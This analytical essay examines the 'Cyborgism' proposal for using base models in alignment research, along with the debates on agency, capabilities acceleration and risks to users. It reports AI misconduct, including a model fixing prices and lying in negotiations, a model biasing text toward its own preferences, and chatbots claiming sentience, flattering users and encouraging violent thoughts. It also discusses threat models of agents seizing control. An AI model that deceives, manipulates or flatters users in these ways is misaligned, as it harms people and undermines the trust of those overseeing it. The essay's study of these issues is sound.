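The measured advantages of base models are mostly in variety, but *Cyborgism* makes a larger claim about safety. Kees and janus expect powerful autonomous agents to eventually take control of the long-term future from humanity unless people coordinate to prevent it. They want to get as much useful thinking as possible out of AI before then, without making the loss of control happen sooner. They argue that building automated research assistants would make it happen sooner, because improving such an assistant makes it a better agent.

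### What base models lack

Kees and janus list four things a base model would need before it could replace a human researcher. The first is goal-directedness. An agent with a goal tends to reach the same result from many starting points, and it corrects its course when disturbed. By contrast, changing one word near the beginning of a base model's text can lead to a completely different result.

The second is long-term coherence. The model can take in only a limited stretch of text, and everything it has written so far becomes evidence about what kind of text this is. If it answers a question wrongly, the document looks like one that contains mistakes, so more of them become likely. Third, a base model is poorly grounded in the present. Apart from general knowledge, it has only the prompt, and it can't reliably give today's date unless the prompt includes it. Finally, it isn't robust. Small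 oddities accumulate as it generates, until the text resembles nothing in its training data and its behaviour is hard to constrain.

AI companies treat these as faults to repair. Kees and janus call them "missing pieces" of a dangerous agent, and think anyone who supplies one brings such an agent closer. They add that automated assistants would be useful for only a short time. A model is a poor substitute for a researcher until it has the missing pieces, and by then an agent capable of taking control is probably not far off, so most of the help would come when the danger was greatest.

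A later example gives some support to their distrust of agents. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. This is far from an agent taking control of the future, and that part of the argument remains a forecast.

Kees and janus also say that alignment researchers don't need many of the fixes that companies make to models, partly to avoid embarrassing headlines. A reader objected that some embarrassing outputs reveal a real defect. If a model writes "Men are doctors; women are nurses" when it isn't playing a character who believes this, its picture of the world is probably distorted, and a researcher should be wary of using it. Kees and janus accept that tuned models have advantages for work that calls for something like an agent.

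### Why oracles and genies count as agents

Kees and janus reject the idea that a system that only answers questions or follows orders is a safe compromise, because they think building one requires the same missing pieces as building an agent. A genie, meaning a system that follows orders, has to plan, keep track of what it has done and cope with surprises if it is told to write and send an angry letter to the coal industry. An agent has to do the same things, and the main difference is that the genie then waits for another order.

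An oracle has to break a hard question into smaller ones and work through them without getting lost. It needs current facts and has to give reliable answers. It also has to try to answer, which a base model doesn't do. Kees and janus conclude that an oracle looks much like an agent in a box with a narrow channel to the outside world. They leave open whether a finished oracle would be safe, but they object to the research needed to build it, which would also help people build agents.

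This shows that the two kinds of system share many skills, but some of those skills can improve without making a system more like an agent. Kees and janus point out that making Wikipedia more accurate makes it more useful but not more agentic. Improving accuracy may therefore be safer than increasing goal-directedness.

Kees and janus use the example of a missile to explain why they still expect the two to go together. An engineer can improve a missile's shape and the system that aims it but can't predict every gust of wind, so the engineer installs a computer that steers the missile towards its target in flight. The missile is now much more useful because it has taken over a little of the work of pursuing the goal. Kees and janus worry that people will be tempted to do the same with cyborg tools, since someone could always record how people steer a model and train a machine to do it for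 them.

### Using the same traits as strengths

Kees and janus propose that the human supply what the base model lacks. People find it fairly easy to keep a goal in mind, remember where a long argument was heading, know what year it is and discard nonsense. Kees and janus reverse the usual roles, describing the human as a research assistant whose job is to keep an erratic genius, the model, on task.

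The model's weaknesses then become useful. Because it has no goal of its own, it will follow whatever line of thought the person starts, whereas an agent would keep steering the work back towards its own preferences. The model's short memory also helps. A researcher who has spent a month on one approach can't choose to forget it, but can delete it from the prompt and see how the model tackles the problem without it.

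A model with no fixed identity can also write in many roles and will reason from false or impossible premises, which Kees and janus found ChatGPT reluctant to do. High variance is valuable for a similar reason to branching. Researchers can discard most of what the model writes and keep the best, so its worst answers matter less to them than to a company selling a chatbot.

Research on simulated survey respondents gives some support to the claim about roles. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) cites several findings that chat models give similar outputs whichever identity the prompt assigns, and that base models match the distribution of human survey answers more closely. It also cites a finding that models can describe the distribution of opinions more accurately than they reproduce it when sampled. Asking a model to estimate how common a view is may therefore work better than generating 100 imaginary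 respondents. Matching public opinion is also a much easier test than producing the criticism a particular expert would make.

One supporter in the comments on *Cyborgism* liked the plan because it doesn't hide the hard part of alignment. A plan to build an AI that solves alignment leaves open how to make that AI trustworthy. A calculator, by contrast, lets people do otherwise impractical work while still deciding what to calculate. The comparison fits the aim of cyborgism, but base models, unlike calculators, don't give reliable answers.

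### Building tools and training researchers

Kees and janus want developers to build more tools like Loom that give people close control of a base model, and they want alignment researchers to become skilled at using them.

Kees and janus suggest several additions to what a user sees. A smaller model could explore ahead and estimate where the text is likely to go. The logit lens, which reads a network's provisional predictions from its intermediate layers, could show how early the prediction settled on a word. A display of the network's attention could show whether it was drawing on much earlier text or only the last few words. Users might also adjust the hidden variables that shape a text. With an image generator, moving in the right direction through the model's internal space can make a face smile, but they say this is hard to do with text.

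Researchers would practise with these tools until they could roughly predict a model's responses. Kees and janus expect the model to be most useful for spotting connections. They imagine a group of students stuck on a problem when a graduate student walks in and recognises its general structure from another field. A model might do this more often, because it is trained on a wider range of text than any graduate student has read. It might also turn a formal argument into an intuitive one, which would help people from different backgrounds work together. The post doesn't say how to measure a researcher's skill with these tools, so it would be hard to tell whether a training programme was working.

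The longer-term idea is a "neocortex prosthesis", named after the outer layer of the brain. Kees, who claims no background in neuroscience, suggests that the brain learns mostly by prediction and contains a generative model something like GPT. Kees cites as evidence a family of theories about the brain, the success of predictive training in machine learning, and the vividness of dreams, but calls the likeness to GPT the most tenuous part.

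If the likeness holds, people could use a language model in the ways they already use their imaginations. They might ask what a friend would say about a plan, or produce many ideas before discarding most of them. They might also imagine that the plan has failed and ask why. The post then lists steps in increasing order of strangeness, all of them speculative:

1. People learn to use a language model as they use their own imagination.
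2. Better software makes this faster and easier, as Loom already does for generating ideas and pruning them.
3. Developers adapt models using records of cyborgs at work, perhaps with a personal model for each user.
4. People share their personal models, forming what the post calls "hiveminds".
5. Hardware adds other signals, such as recordings of brain activity, and could display information in the user's field of view.

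The first two steps would make sense even if the theory of the brain were wrong. The third is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan, because a model trained on records of people steering might learn to steer. Kees and janus acknowledge in a footnote that careless work of this kind could become ordinary capabilities research.

### Whether the person is the only one steering

The safety argument requires that only the human's preferences steer the process of thought. Kees and janus use "steer" to mean that preferences nudge the process at critical points and that these nudges add up.

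David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, commented that the most fundamental objection was that nobody has a way to tell whether someone who becomes part of a cyborg is still in charge of it. Another commenter agreed that the question was critical, but asked whether it was any more worrying for cyborgs than for other systems that include a human.

Work done with a base model is in one respect harder to evaluate than work delegated to an agent. Someone who gives an agent a task can compare the result with the request, but Janus almost always expects the purpose of a long text to change while working on it. A researcher might set out to criticise a proposal and finish by defending it. The model might have helped them discover something or led them astray, and they have no original request to check the result against.

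Another participant said that either the person is in control, the machine is, or the truth lies somewhere in between. Someone replied that a failure would look less like a struggle for control and more like an "emergent goal structure" that neither the person nor the model had at the start. Suppose a researcher keeps choosing the more dramatic of two objections because it is more interesting to read. Each choice makes the prompt more dramatic, so the next completions are more dramatic too. After 30 rounds the text predicts catastrophe, although neither the researcher nor the model started with the goal of reaching that conclusion.

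A later commenter went further and argued that steering also happens inside the model's completions. The commenter was enthusiastic about cyborgism and thought that "the human is doing the steering" captures something important, but called it false as an unconditional statement. Simple arithmetic supports this objection, because a person who makes 100 choices among paragraphs still leaves nearly everything else in an 8,000-word text to the model.

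Many of the choices left to the model may not matter, but even a model with no preferences can influence a text, because biases can add up in the same way. A model that keeps comparing time to a river will pull an essay towards rivers, and a model trained mostly on one side of a debate may pull an argument towards that side. The definition in *Cyborgism* excludes rival preferences but doesn't cover biases, which could mislead a researcher just as badly.

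The person who proposed the emergent goal structure still thought cyborgs would be easier to keep safe than autonomous AI in most ways. A cyborg whose only agent is a person can't rapidly redesign itself, so problems should develop gradually. People also have long experience with technologies that influence how they think, but human psychology adds complications. These points suggest that a failure would do limited damage, but not that the human would remain in control.

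An experiment could test the stronger claim that only the human steers the research. Several researchers could each work on the same open question twice, once with each of two base models trained on different data. If their conclusions depended more on the model than on the researcher, the claim would be hard to defend.

### The human bottleneck

Even a person who stays in control can read and judge only so fast. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If a model helps with a share *p* of the work and makes that share *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

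1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

One commenter on *Cyborgism* considered the extreme case in which the work delegated to the model takes the person no time. Delegating half the work then makes research at most twice as fast, and delegating 90% at most ten times as fast. A cyborg gains less, because the person has to read and choose throughout the part the model helps with. The last column assumes the model only halves the time that part takes.

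| Share of the work the model helps with | Speed-up if that share takes no time | Speed-up if that share takes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| One-third | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.8 |

A second commenter concluded that this is why agents are more effective than simulators, and said they would be very surprised if cyborgism raised the rate of research by even 50%. That was a guess, and nobody in the discussion had measurements. If the model halves the time for the tasks it helps with, a 50% gain requires those tasks to normally take up two-thirds of the researcher's time. That would be hard to achieve for a researcher who also runs experiments, reads papers and talks to colleagues.

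The same commenter pointed to the "long tail", the rare cases that an automated system handles badly. If one step in 100 goes wrong and nobody knows which, a person has to check all 100. Automation may therefore bring most of its time savings only when the system is reliable enough to work without the person, an arrangement that cyborgism rejects.

In reply, another participant accepted that fully automated AI would eventually outcompete human-steered AI, but argued that people should still build tools to keep humans involved for as long as possible, since nobody knows how far human-steered AI can go. On this view, slower research may be worth accepting for the sake of safety, but it helps only if the people doing it finish their work before others build dangerous agents.

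Kees and janus accept that doing today's work faster "will only buy us so much", but they hope that cyborgs will have thoughts that people couldn't have had alone. Amdahl's law doesn't limit this kind of gain, because the law only covers doing the same job faster. If one completion out of 300 exposes a fatal flaw in a researcher's approach, it might save a year, however long the other 299 took to read. Kees and janus admit that most of their evidence is anecdotal, and janus reported that GPT-3 had helped alignment work mainly indirectly.

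### Goals in the model and goals in its characters

Cyborgism also assumes that a base model has no goals of its own. In an experiment that bears on this assumption, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model, a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the model will calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, one of its favourite tasks, and if it lands tails, the model will write a program to poison a city's water supply, one of its least favourite. The message stops just before the result, and the model continues from there.

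The chat model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues repeated the test with 50 combinations of liked and disliked tasks, swapping which task went with heads. The chat model consistently favoured the result paired with the liked task. The base model that Anthropic had trained it from typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

This is good evidence that post-training can bias a text towards what the assistant prefers, even in a passage where the user is speaking. A cyborg who uses a chat model to continue documents may therefore get slanted text. The result is weaker evidence that the base model has no preferences, because the tasks came from a list of the chat model's likes and dislikes. A base model with other preferences could have produced the same even split.

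Chat models don't always behave like assistants outside a conversation. When Marks and colleagues removed the chat formatting and gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", it continued the text as part of a computer file, as a base model might well have done.

In what Marks and colleagues call the "operating system" view, only the characters have goals. In the opposite "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the model has alien goals of its own. The "router" view is between these two, and holds that post-training creates a simple mechanism that switches between characters to pursue a goal, such as keeping the user engaged. Cyborgism takes the "operating system" view of base models, as do most discussions.

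If simulated characters have goals, a cyborg isn't working alone. Janus used GPT-3 to develop and criticise alignment ideas in dialogue with simulated alignment researchers, and to generate comment sections for draft posts. A simulated researcher may defend a favourite theory as stubbornly as a real one, and this can influence the person's thinking. The person can remove the character by deleting a few paragraphs, which gives them more control than they would have over an independent agent, but they first have to notice the influence.

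A story can also develop in a direction that none of its characters intends. Marks and colleagues call this "narrative agency", and their example is an assistant that is helpful at first and later becomes corrupted, like the hero of the TV series *Breaking Bad*. They discuss it as a risk in chat models, but the tendency would come from stories in the pretraining data, so base models should have it too. Janus's first historical simulations quickly became surrealism, science fiction and psychological horror. For the same reason, a long session about the future of AI could turn towards disaster, and a researcher might mistake the resulting story for a forecast.

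The persona selection model also changes what it means to say that base models lack goal-directedness. Marks and colleagues cite research that found a pattern of internal activity linked to the assistant character in chat models. The same pattern exists in the base models those chat models were trained from, where it seems to represent people who behave like assistants. In another study they cite, fewer than 1% of the features examined were specific to the post-trained model. If post-training mostly selects and refines a character, then a base model can already write characters who plan and pursue goals, and lacks only a default one. Its safety would then depend heavily on what the user asks it to write and on whether a program carries out what the characters decide.

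The same research weakens one of the arguments against agents. Kees and janus object that an agent's preferences are hidden deep in a neural network. Marks and colleagues think researchers may be able to find them, because an assistant built from humanlike characters should have recognisable traits such as ambition or resentment. They describe work on versions of GPT-4o that became broadly harmful after narrow training. Researchers found an internal feature that also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and by adjusting this feature they could strengthen or suppress the harmful behaviour.

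That method may stop working if further training gives models goals that belong to no character. Reinforcement learning can produce skilled goal-seeking from scratch, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go without human games to copy. Marks and colleagues did not notice their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training, but they think it could become much less useful as post-training continues to grow.

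## Whether the tools also speed up capabilities research

Cyborgism could backfire by speeding up capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful. In *Cyborgism*, Kees and janus describe a direct and an indirect way this could happen. In the direct route, cyborgists make their tools more like agents while trying to make them more useful. In the indirect route, capabilities researchers adopt the tools and work faster. Kees and janus worry most about the indirect route.

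### From useful tools to agents

Kees and janus compare AI systems on two dimensions, usefulness and agency, and want systems that are very useful but hardly agents. However, nearly every improvement they can think of increases both, as when an engineer lets a missile steer itself. They also distrust arguments that a system isn't an agent because its developers used no reinforcement learning, or because it needs approval before acting. If it does what an agent would typically do, they think its developers have probably built an agent by a new method.

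Loom could speed up capabilities research because its records of users' choices can serve as training data. When a user continues from one of five completions, the tree stores the prompt, the chosen text and the four rejected ones. That makes four pairs of a better and a worse response, which is the kind of data developers use for preference alignment. A developer could train a reward model on these pairs and have it choose the branches instead of a person. The tree also records where the user gave up on a branch and went back, which could help train a model to correct itself.

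In the appendix's wish list, janus asks for custom models trained on personal data, including records of a user's interactions with models, and for tools that collect such data with less effort. Janus also proposes collecting human feedback during everyday work and training on it. All this would make a cyborg's tools fit the user better, but it is also much of what someone would need to replace the user. Kees and janus advise staying vigilant and working only where the trade-off between usefulness and agency is easy to see, but they give no rule for when a tool has gone too far.

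Other developers have already automated parts of the steering. Narrative Studio searches a story tree for promising branches, and Wang and colleagues' router determines when a base model should supply the next word. Neither project needed records of cyborgs at work. Such records would probably add little to what companies already have, because looms have few users, while any chat service that lets people regenerate an answer can collect similar choices on a much larger scale.

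### The same tools in other hands

Kees and janus hope that their tools will help alignment research more than capabilities research, because alignment research is more verbal and philosophical. Capabilities research is more mathematical and experimental, gets feedback sooner and proceeds largely by trial and error. A tool for exploring ideas in prose should therefore be more useful for defining deception than for tuning a training run.

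They raise two doubts about this themselves. Alignment research may be wordy only because the field is young, in which case good alignment work will eventually look more like capabilities work. And capabilities researchers may not need much understanding to make progress, but thinking more clearly could still help them a lot.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* raises a further doubt. It is most optimistic about automating alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and it suggests that this work could later help automate conceptual alignment research. The essay is about automation, but checking is also a problem for cyborgs, who judge every step themselves. A philosophical argument that sounds right may take months to refute, while a failed training run shows up quickly, so the tools may help capabilities research more than conceptual alignment research.

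An invented example shows why it matters how much more a tool speeds up alignment research than capabilities research. Suppose alignment needs 20 years of work at the present pace and dangerous agents are 10 years away, so half the work will be done in time. A tool that makes alignment research 30% faster, without affecting capabilities research, raises that share to 65%. If every capabilities researcher also adopts the tool and becomes 10% faster, the share is 59%. If they become 30% faster too, the share is back to 50%, and the agents arrive more than two years sooner.

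Kees and janus suggest several barriers to keep the tools within the alignment community. The mildest are to avoid public demonstrations and tools that work well out of the box. If these aren't enough, they would keep much of the work closed and restrict access to new tools. They also say cyborgists must be willing to drop a line of research, or shut down the whole project, if the risk becomes too great.

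They admit that such barriers are likely to be least effective for the most useful tools. A tool that clearly speeds up research gives outsiders a reason to ask for it or copy it. The barriers also hinder alignment work, because a tool that is hard to find and use will put off alignment researchers too.

Cyborgists applied the barriers unevenly. Someone replying to the post said that newer versions of Loom were proprietary or not publicly accessible, and offered access by private message. Another reader saw a screenshot of Bonsai, a version hosted by Conjecture, and couldn't find the program. But the same discussion includes a link to demonstration videos, the original Loom's code was already public, and the Obsidian plugin came out three months later. The plugin's small number of downloads suggests that weak demand limited the tools' spread more than secrecy did.

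### Wentworth's objection

In early 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most people who planned to build AI tools for alignment research would build the wrong ones because they had almost no experience of the hard problems. He compared them to a startup making lab products for biologists when none of its founders had worked in a lab, and he suspected that many had turned to tools to avoid the hard problems. He thought good tools could plausibly double the pace of the steps that hold research up, and perhaps multiply it by five to ten on an optimistic view.

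One of Wentworth's examples of a useless tool is a program that uses a language model to generate random ideas, because he thinks alignment already has plenty. He was less critical of a better programming environment, but said that coding an experiment takes him hours or days, while working out which experiment would be useful takes weeks or months. If capabilities research depends more on running many experiments, as Kees and janus say, a tool that speeds up coding will help that research more than it helps his.

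Several people defended the babbling. One commenter argued that people tend to keep thinking along the same lines, and that a model's loosely related text can usefully redirect them. The commenter thought Loom seemed well suited to this, though it might also teach people to prefer ideas that merely sound sensible. Someone else objected that random search is hopeless when a problem has many dimensions, because each added dimension doubles the number of possibilities.

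Both sides have a point, and simple arithmetic shows where they differ. Suppose a good idea must meet ten independent requirements, and a random idea has an even chance of meeting each. Only about one random idea in 1,000 will meet them all. But if a person can check one requirement at a time, keep what passes and continue from there, as in Loom, the search takes about 20 attempts. This works only for someone who knows the requirements and can tell whether a half-finished idea meets them. Wentworth similarly replied that he cared less about whether a researcher had a new approach than about whether they understood the problem's constraints.

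Another reply questioned whether a lack of expertise was as damaging as Wentworth claimed. Its writer listed tools that had raised research productivity, such as Google Scholar, calculators and coding assistants, and guessed that the best had made research 1.3 to 2 times as productive. Most of these tools were general-purpose, which is encouraging for builders without much alignment experience but discouraging for anyone who wants a tool to help only alignment.

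A more promising suggestion was to choose the subject matter carefully. One participant thought that tools for abstract mathematics were less dangerous than tools that reason about network designs or how to plan better. Wentworth proposed studying what strong researchers keep track of in their heads, such as a running example or the most important constraint, and displaying it on a screen. A tool built around one alignment researcher's habits might be of little use to anyone else, but capabilities researchers could also use a tool that helps them keep track of an example while doing mathematics.

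### The case of step-by-step reasoning

Early users of GPT-3 noticed that the model solved problems better when it wrote out its reasoning first. This technique, now called chain-of-thought prompting, later mattered a great deal to capabilities.

Writing out intermediate steps works because a model does a limited amount of computation for each token. Suppose a shop has seven boxes of 12 pens and 15 of the pens are broken. To give the number of working pens immediately, the model has to multiply and subtract within a single prediction. If it first writes that there are 84 pens, that number is in the context and the model only has to subtract.

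Janus reports having written in 2020 about prompting models to reason step by step and why it works, two years before most people recognised the technique, and says that other heavy users of GPT-3 also knew about it. Reynolds and McDonell included an early form in their 2021 paper. Step-by-step reasoning has since become much more than a prompting technique, because companies now use reinforcement learning to train models to do it.

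It is much less clear that the early users made any difference. Janus doesn't say that any AI company learned the technique from them, and a two-year delay suggests few people were paying attention. Several users also found it independently within months of GPT-3's release, so researchers at the companies would probably have found it soon anyway. At most, the early users may have made the discovery happen slightly sooner. Settling the question would require finding out what the developers who later adopted the technique had read, and when.

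The episode also shows a weakness in the barriers, which mostly concern tools. Chain-of-thought prompting needs no special software, and anyone can use it after reading one sentence about it. Janus thinks the main benefit of working closely with GPT-3 was a better understanding of how such models behave, and gives learning of this technique early as an example. If cyborgism produces this kind of understanding, keeping Loom private does little to contain it. Cyborgists would have to keep quiet about what they learned, which would also keep it from other alignment researchers.

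### What speeds up AI research in 2026

By late 2026, AI was speeding up AI research at some companies, but through the kind of system that Kees and janus opposed. The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluator METR. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

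The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress. Including unreleased models makes a change of pace much harder to deny.

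The share due to AI is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress depends on both research labour and the computing power for experiments:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by about 46%. If the company also doubles its computing power for experiments, progress becomes twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power, and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once this is included. Even so, AI would have prompted some of that spending.

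OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) credits coding agents in particular with speeding up AI research, although their performance remains uneven. Its measures include the number of lines of code changed and the number of research experiments, both of which can rise without a matching gain in model capabilities.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, although AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved. That fits the view that close human involvement limits the speed-up, though the companies may also measure progress differently.

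None of these accounts traces a gain in capabilities to looms or to work with base models. In Anthropic's case this is weak evidence, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Kees and janus proposed the same kind of barrier, which also prevents outsiders from learning how the acceleration happened. Still, a capabilities researcher who can hand an afternoon's work to an agent has little reason to use a loom and choose among paragraphs by hand.

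The indirect route therefore looks less dangerous than Kees and janus feared in 2023, but agents have made the race they worried about harder to win. In the invented example above, a tool that made alignment research 30% faster raised the share finished in time from 50% to 65%. If agents meanwhile double the pace of capabilities research, that share drops to about a third. Alignment researchers could keep up by using agents too, but that would mean handing over their work in the way cyborgism was meant to avoid.

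## Risks to the judgement and mental health of users

Researchers who practise cyborgism spend hours reading text that a model generates from their own words and choices. Early users warned that this could upset people and distort their judgement. Psychiatrists and computer scientists have since begun to study people who developed delusions while using chatbots, but none of the studies below covers users of base models.

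### Immersion

A commenter on *Cyborgism* who had worked in a similar way, using git to track branches, described losing any barrier between their thoughts and the generated text. They compared this to a video game in which the player stops noticing the controller. In this state, a character's remarks could hurt them, and a model can produce any remark that has a non-zero probability.

The same person warned about losing sleep, especially for people who feel responsible for the world's problems. They added that a model tends to continue a despairing passage with more despair. They advised steering the text towards solutions and leaving any branch about a problem that nobody can solve, such as the heat death of the universe. A base model is not trained to step in as a helpful assistant, so the spiral may continue until the user changes the text, which is harder for someone who is already tired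 and upset.

This hazard is hard to remove because it is close to what cyborgists want. Kees and janus hope that people will learn to steer a model as if it were part of their own cognition. Janus had experienced the same loss of a barrier and designed interfaces to produce it, on the principle that a good interface should be invisible. Another commenter welcomed the experience and had felt most completely themselves when mixing their thoughts with the model's in AI Dungeon.

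Janus replied that seeing many completions at once breaks some of the immersion, because it shows that each one is arbitrary. Branches can disagree about facts that a real person's past would have settled, such as whether a character is a man or a woman, or whether they had been lying.

Seeing a character's replies conflict doesn't protect everyone. Someone who had fallen in love with a character in a chat window told janus that they had regenerated its replies and seen them conflict. They reasoned that a person would also speak differently if startled by a loud noise. They showed the character its other replies, and it agreed that the differences made sense. When janus objected that a noise couldn't change a person's whole past, they answered that they could still love someone with amnesia.

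Janus also argued that working with a base model causes less emotional attachment than talking to one stable character through a chat interface. This is plausible, because a character in a base model's text can change or vanish within a paragraph. But janus has described feeling intense emotions towards simulacra and often feeling more understood by them than by almost any human.

Janus thought only psychologically healthy and resilient people should become cyborgs, but nobody in the discussion proposed a way to test for resilience. Another participant agreed that base models carry a real risk and can be addictive for someone who wants to escape the world. Janus expected people who cared about alignment to stay on task, partly because the experience is both fun and disturbing and keeps reminding them why the problem matters. Those reminders could also make it hard for an anxious person to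 sleep.

### Keeping the branches that feel true

Janus admitted to still being affected by completions that feel true, "for better or for worse". A person who keeps those completions and discards the rest will build a text that seems to confirm what they already believed.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a training method makes models deceptive, and asks a base model to continue a review of the method. Assume the model has a little relevant knowledge, so 60% of its completions agree with the researcher if the suspicion is right, and 40% agree if it is wrong. The researcher generates five completions and keeps one that agrees.

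| What the researcher finds | Chance if the suspicion is right | Chance if it is wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single random completion agrees | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| At least one of five agrees | 99% | 92% | 1.07 |

A single random completion that agrees with the researcher's suspicion is weak evidence for it, but one picked from five because it agrees is almost no evidence. Suppose the researcher starts out 50% sure and repeats this four times from the original prompt. If they take one random completion each time and all four agree, they should be 84% sure. If they instead pick an agreeing completion from five each time, they should be only 57% sure, but they may feel 84% sure if they forget the completions they discarded.

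When a user continues from each paragraph they choose, later completions become more likely to support the user's suspicion, whether or not it is right. This makes the problem worse, as it did for the researcher who kept choosing the more dramatic objection.

Counting the discarded completions recovers most of the lost information. If four of the five agree with the suspicion, the evidence is 3.4 to one in its favour. If only one agrees, the evidence is 3.4 to one against it. The researcher could keep the same paragraph in both cases. Loom saves the rejected branches, so a user can count them. Even a full count overstates the evidence, because all five completions come from the same model and share its biases.

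Something similar happened to janus in the AI Dungeon period. Once janus could choose among up to a dozen completions at a time, the stories improved so much that janus was at times almost convinced that the company had installed a stronger model or that the model was learning from the sessions. Neither was true, and janus later attributed the scene with the Loom manual to selection among completions.

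### Mistaking a character for the model

A simulacrum's statements about itself are generated text, but readers can easily mistake them for the model's reports about itself. Janus noticed that when GPT-3's text starts to loop, the model sometimes infers that it is GPT-2. This is a sensible guess from the text, since GPT-2 was more prone to looping, but it is false.

Janus also expects future models to recognise their own output as machine-written more often as people publish more about the habits of GPT models. A model's correct statement about itself could therefore come from the same kind of guess, and wouldn't show that the model had any access to its own workings.

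Selecting among replies can make such statements more striking. In *What Claude Saw Below*, a researcher kept regenerating a Claude model's reply to an open-ended prompt. The early replies seemed fairly harmless, but the twelfth, in widely spaced letters, began "I have been reading your papers Luke". The system had a saved memory containing names and work projects, which had shaped the earlier replies too. It could therefore write this without being aware of the researcher. Someone who saw only the twelfth reply might well think the model was trying to reach them.

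*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025), an essay for people who believe they have woken a chatbot into consciousness, explains how a conversation can produce this impression. It quotes an anonymous user who at first treated the chatbot's consciousness as a hypothetical. The user asked leading questions and got leading replies without realising it at the time. They reported having a psychotic episode that lasted about a week and a half, and said they had no personal or family history of mental illness.

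The essay attributes this partly to post-training, which rewards replies that people like, and partly to a model's skill at inferring from small clues who wrote a text and where it is going. Base models have that skill too. If a prompt shows someone asking a newly awakened machine how it feels, a base model is likely to continue the text with the machine describing its feelings.

The essay warns researchers about the same mechanism. If a user comes across as a serious researcher close to solving a fundamental problem, the chatbot will respond like the assistant in a film about their success, whether the idea is good or bad. Asking it to be "brutally honest" makes it harsher, but no better at telling good ideas from bad ones. Cyborgs who ask simulated experts to criticise a draft also face this problem, since an expert simulated by a base model may approve or object simply because that fits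 the type of document being generated.

A researcher at AE Studio, an AI company, replied that the essay risked assuming that claims of consciousness are delusions. In work it had not yet published, the company had found that strengthening a model's deception-related features made it deny having experiences, while suppressing them made it claim to have some. The essay's author agreed that AI consciousness is an open question, but maintained that special conversations with particular users don't awaken it. Neither position is a reason to believe what a character in a base model's text says about its own consciousness, since a character in another branch may say the opposite.

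### A dispute over an AI agent's comment

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether long use of models has changed someone's judgement. A dispute on LessWrong, the forum where *Cyborgism* appeared, illustrates this. An AI agent that janus was running with a Claude Sonnet chat model submitted a comment on janus's post "Simulators". A moderator rejected the comment but eventually approved it after janus vouched for it.

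The comment described experiments on "base model mode", in which a chat model, given the right prompt, continues text much as a base model would. According to janus, the agent really had run the experiments, using a script that called another copy of itself, and the findings were probably new. Janus had told the agent about the phenomenon beforehand.

In a 2026 discussion, the moderator said the comment resembled the accounts of chatbots exploring their own consciousness that the forum receives about 20 times a day and normally rejects. The moderator guessed that talking to AI too much had warped janus's judgement, but allowed that the comment might have some value they weren't seeing.

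Others disagreed. One thought the episode showed a difference in taste, and that if janus was making a mistake, it was more likely because of ordinary fondness for the models than because they had manipulated janus. Another found the comment interesting and unlike the usual submissions, but wouldn't trust its results. The moderator hadn't checked closely whether the agent had run the experiments.

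Repeating the experiments could show whether the comment was accurate, but not whether janus's judgement had changed. Janus doesn't think long use of language models has done any psychological harm. A person's own report is weak evidence when their judgement is in question, but so is a stranger's reaction to one comment.

One participant decided to stop reading anything by janus as a precaution. Another suggested keeping a reserve of AI safety researchers who never talk to models. The group would be useful for comparison, but its members would know the models only second-hand.

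### Evidence from chatbot users

The most detailed evidence on delusions comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample of 560 by hand. The model's labels matched the human labels about as closely as the researchers' labels matched one another.

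Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and showed signs of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, in more than 80%. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

The logs also give some indirect evidence about dependence. Conversations tended to go on for much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship. Attachment may keep people talking, or people who talk longer may become more attached, and Moore and colleagues can't tell which.

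One participant asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into several conversations, revising it between them. The chatbot told the user they had built "a symbolic consciousness scaffolding". Base-model users also preserve a character by copying its description into new prompts, so a character can persist without post-training.

*DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots on 677 conversation histories built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. These newer chatbots still showed behaviours typical of such spirals.

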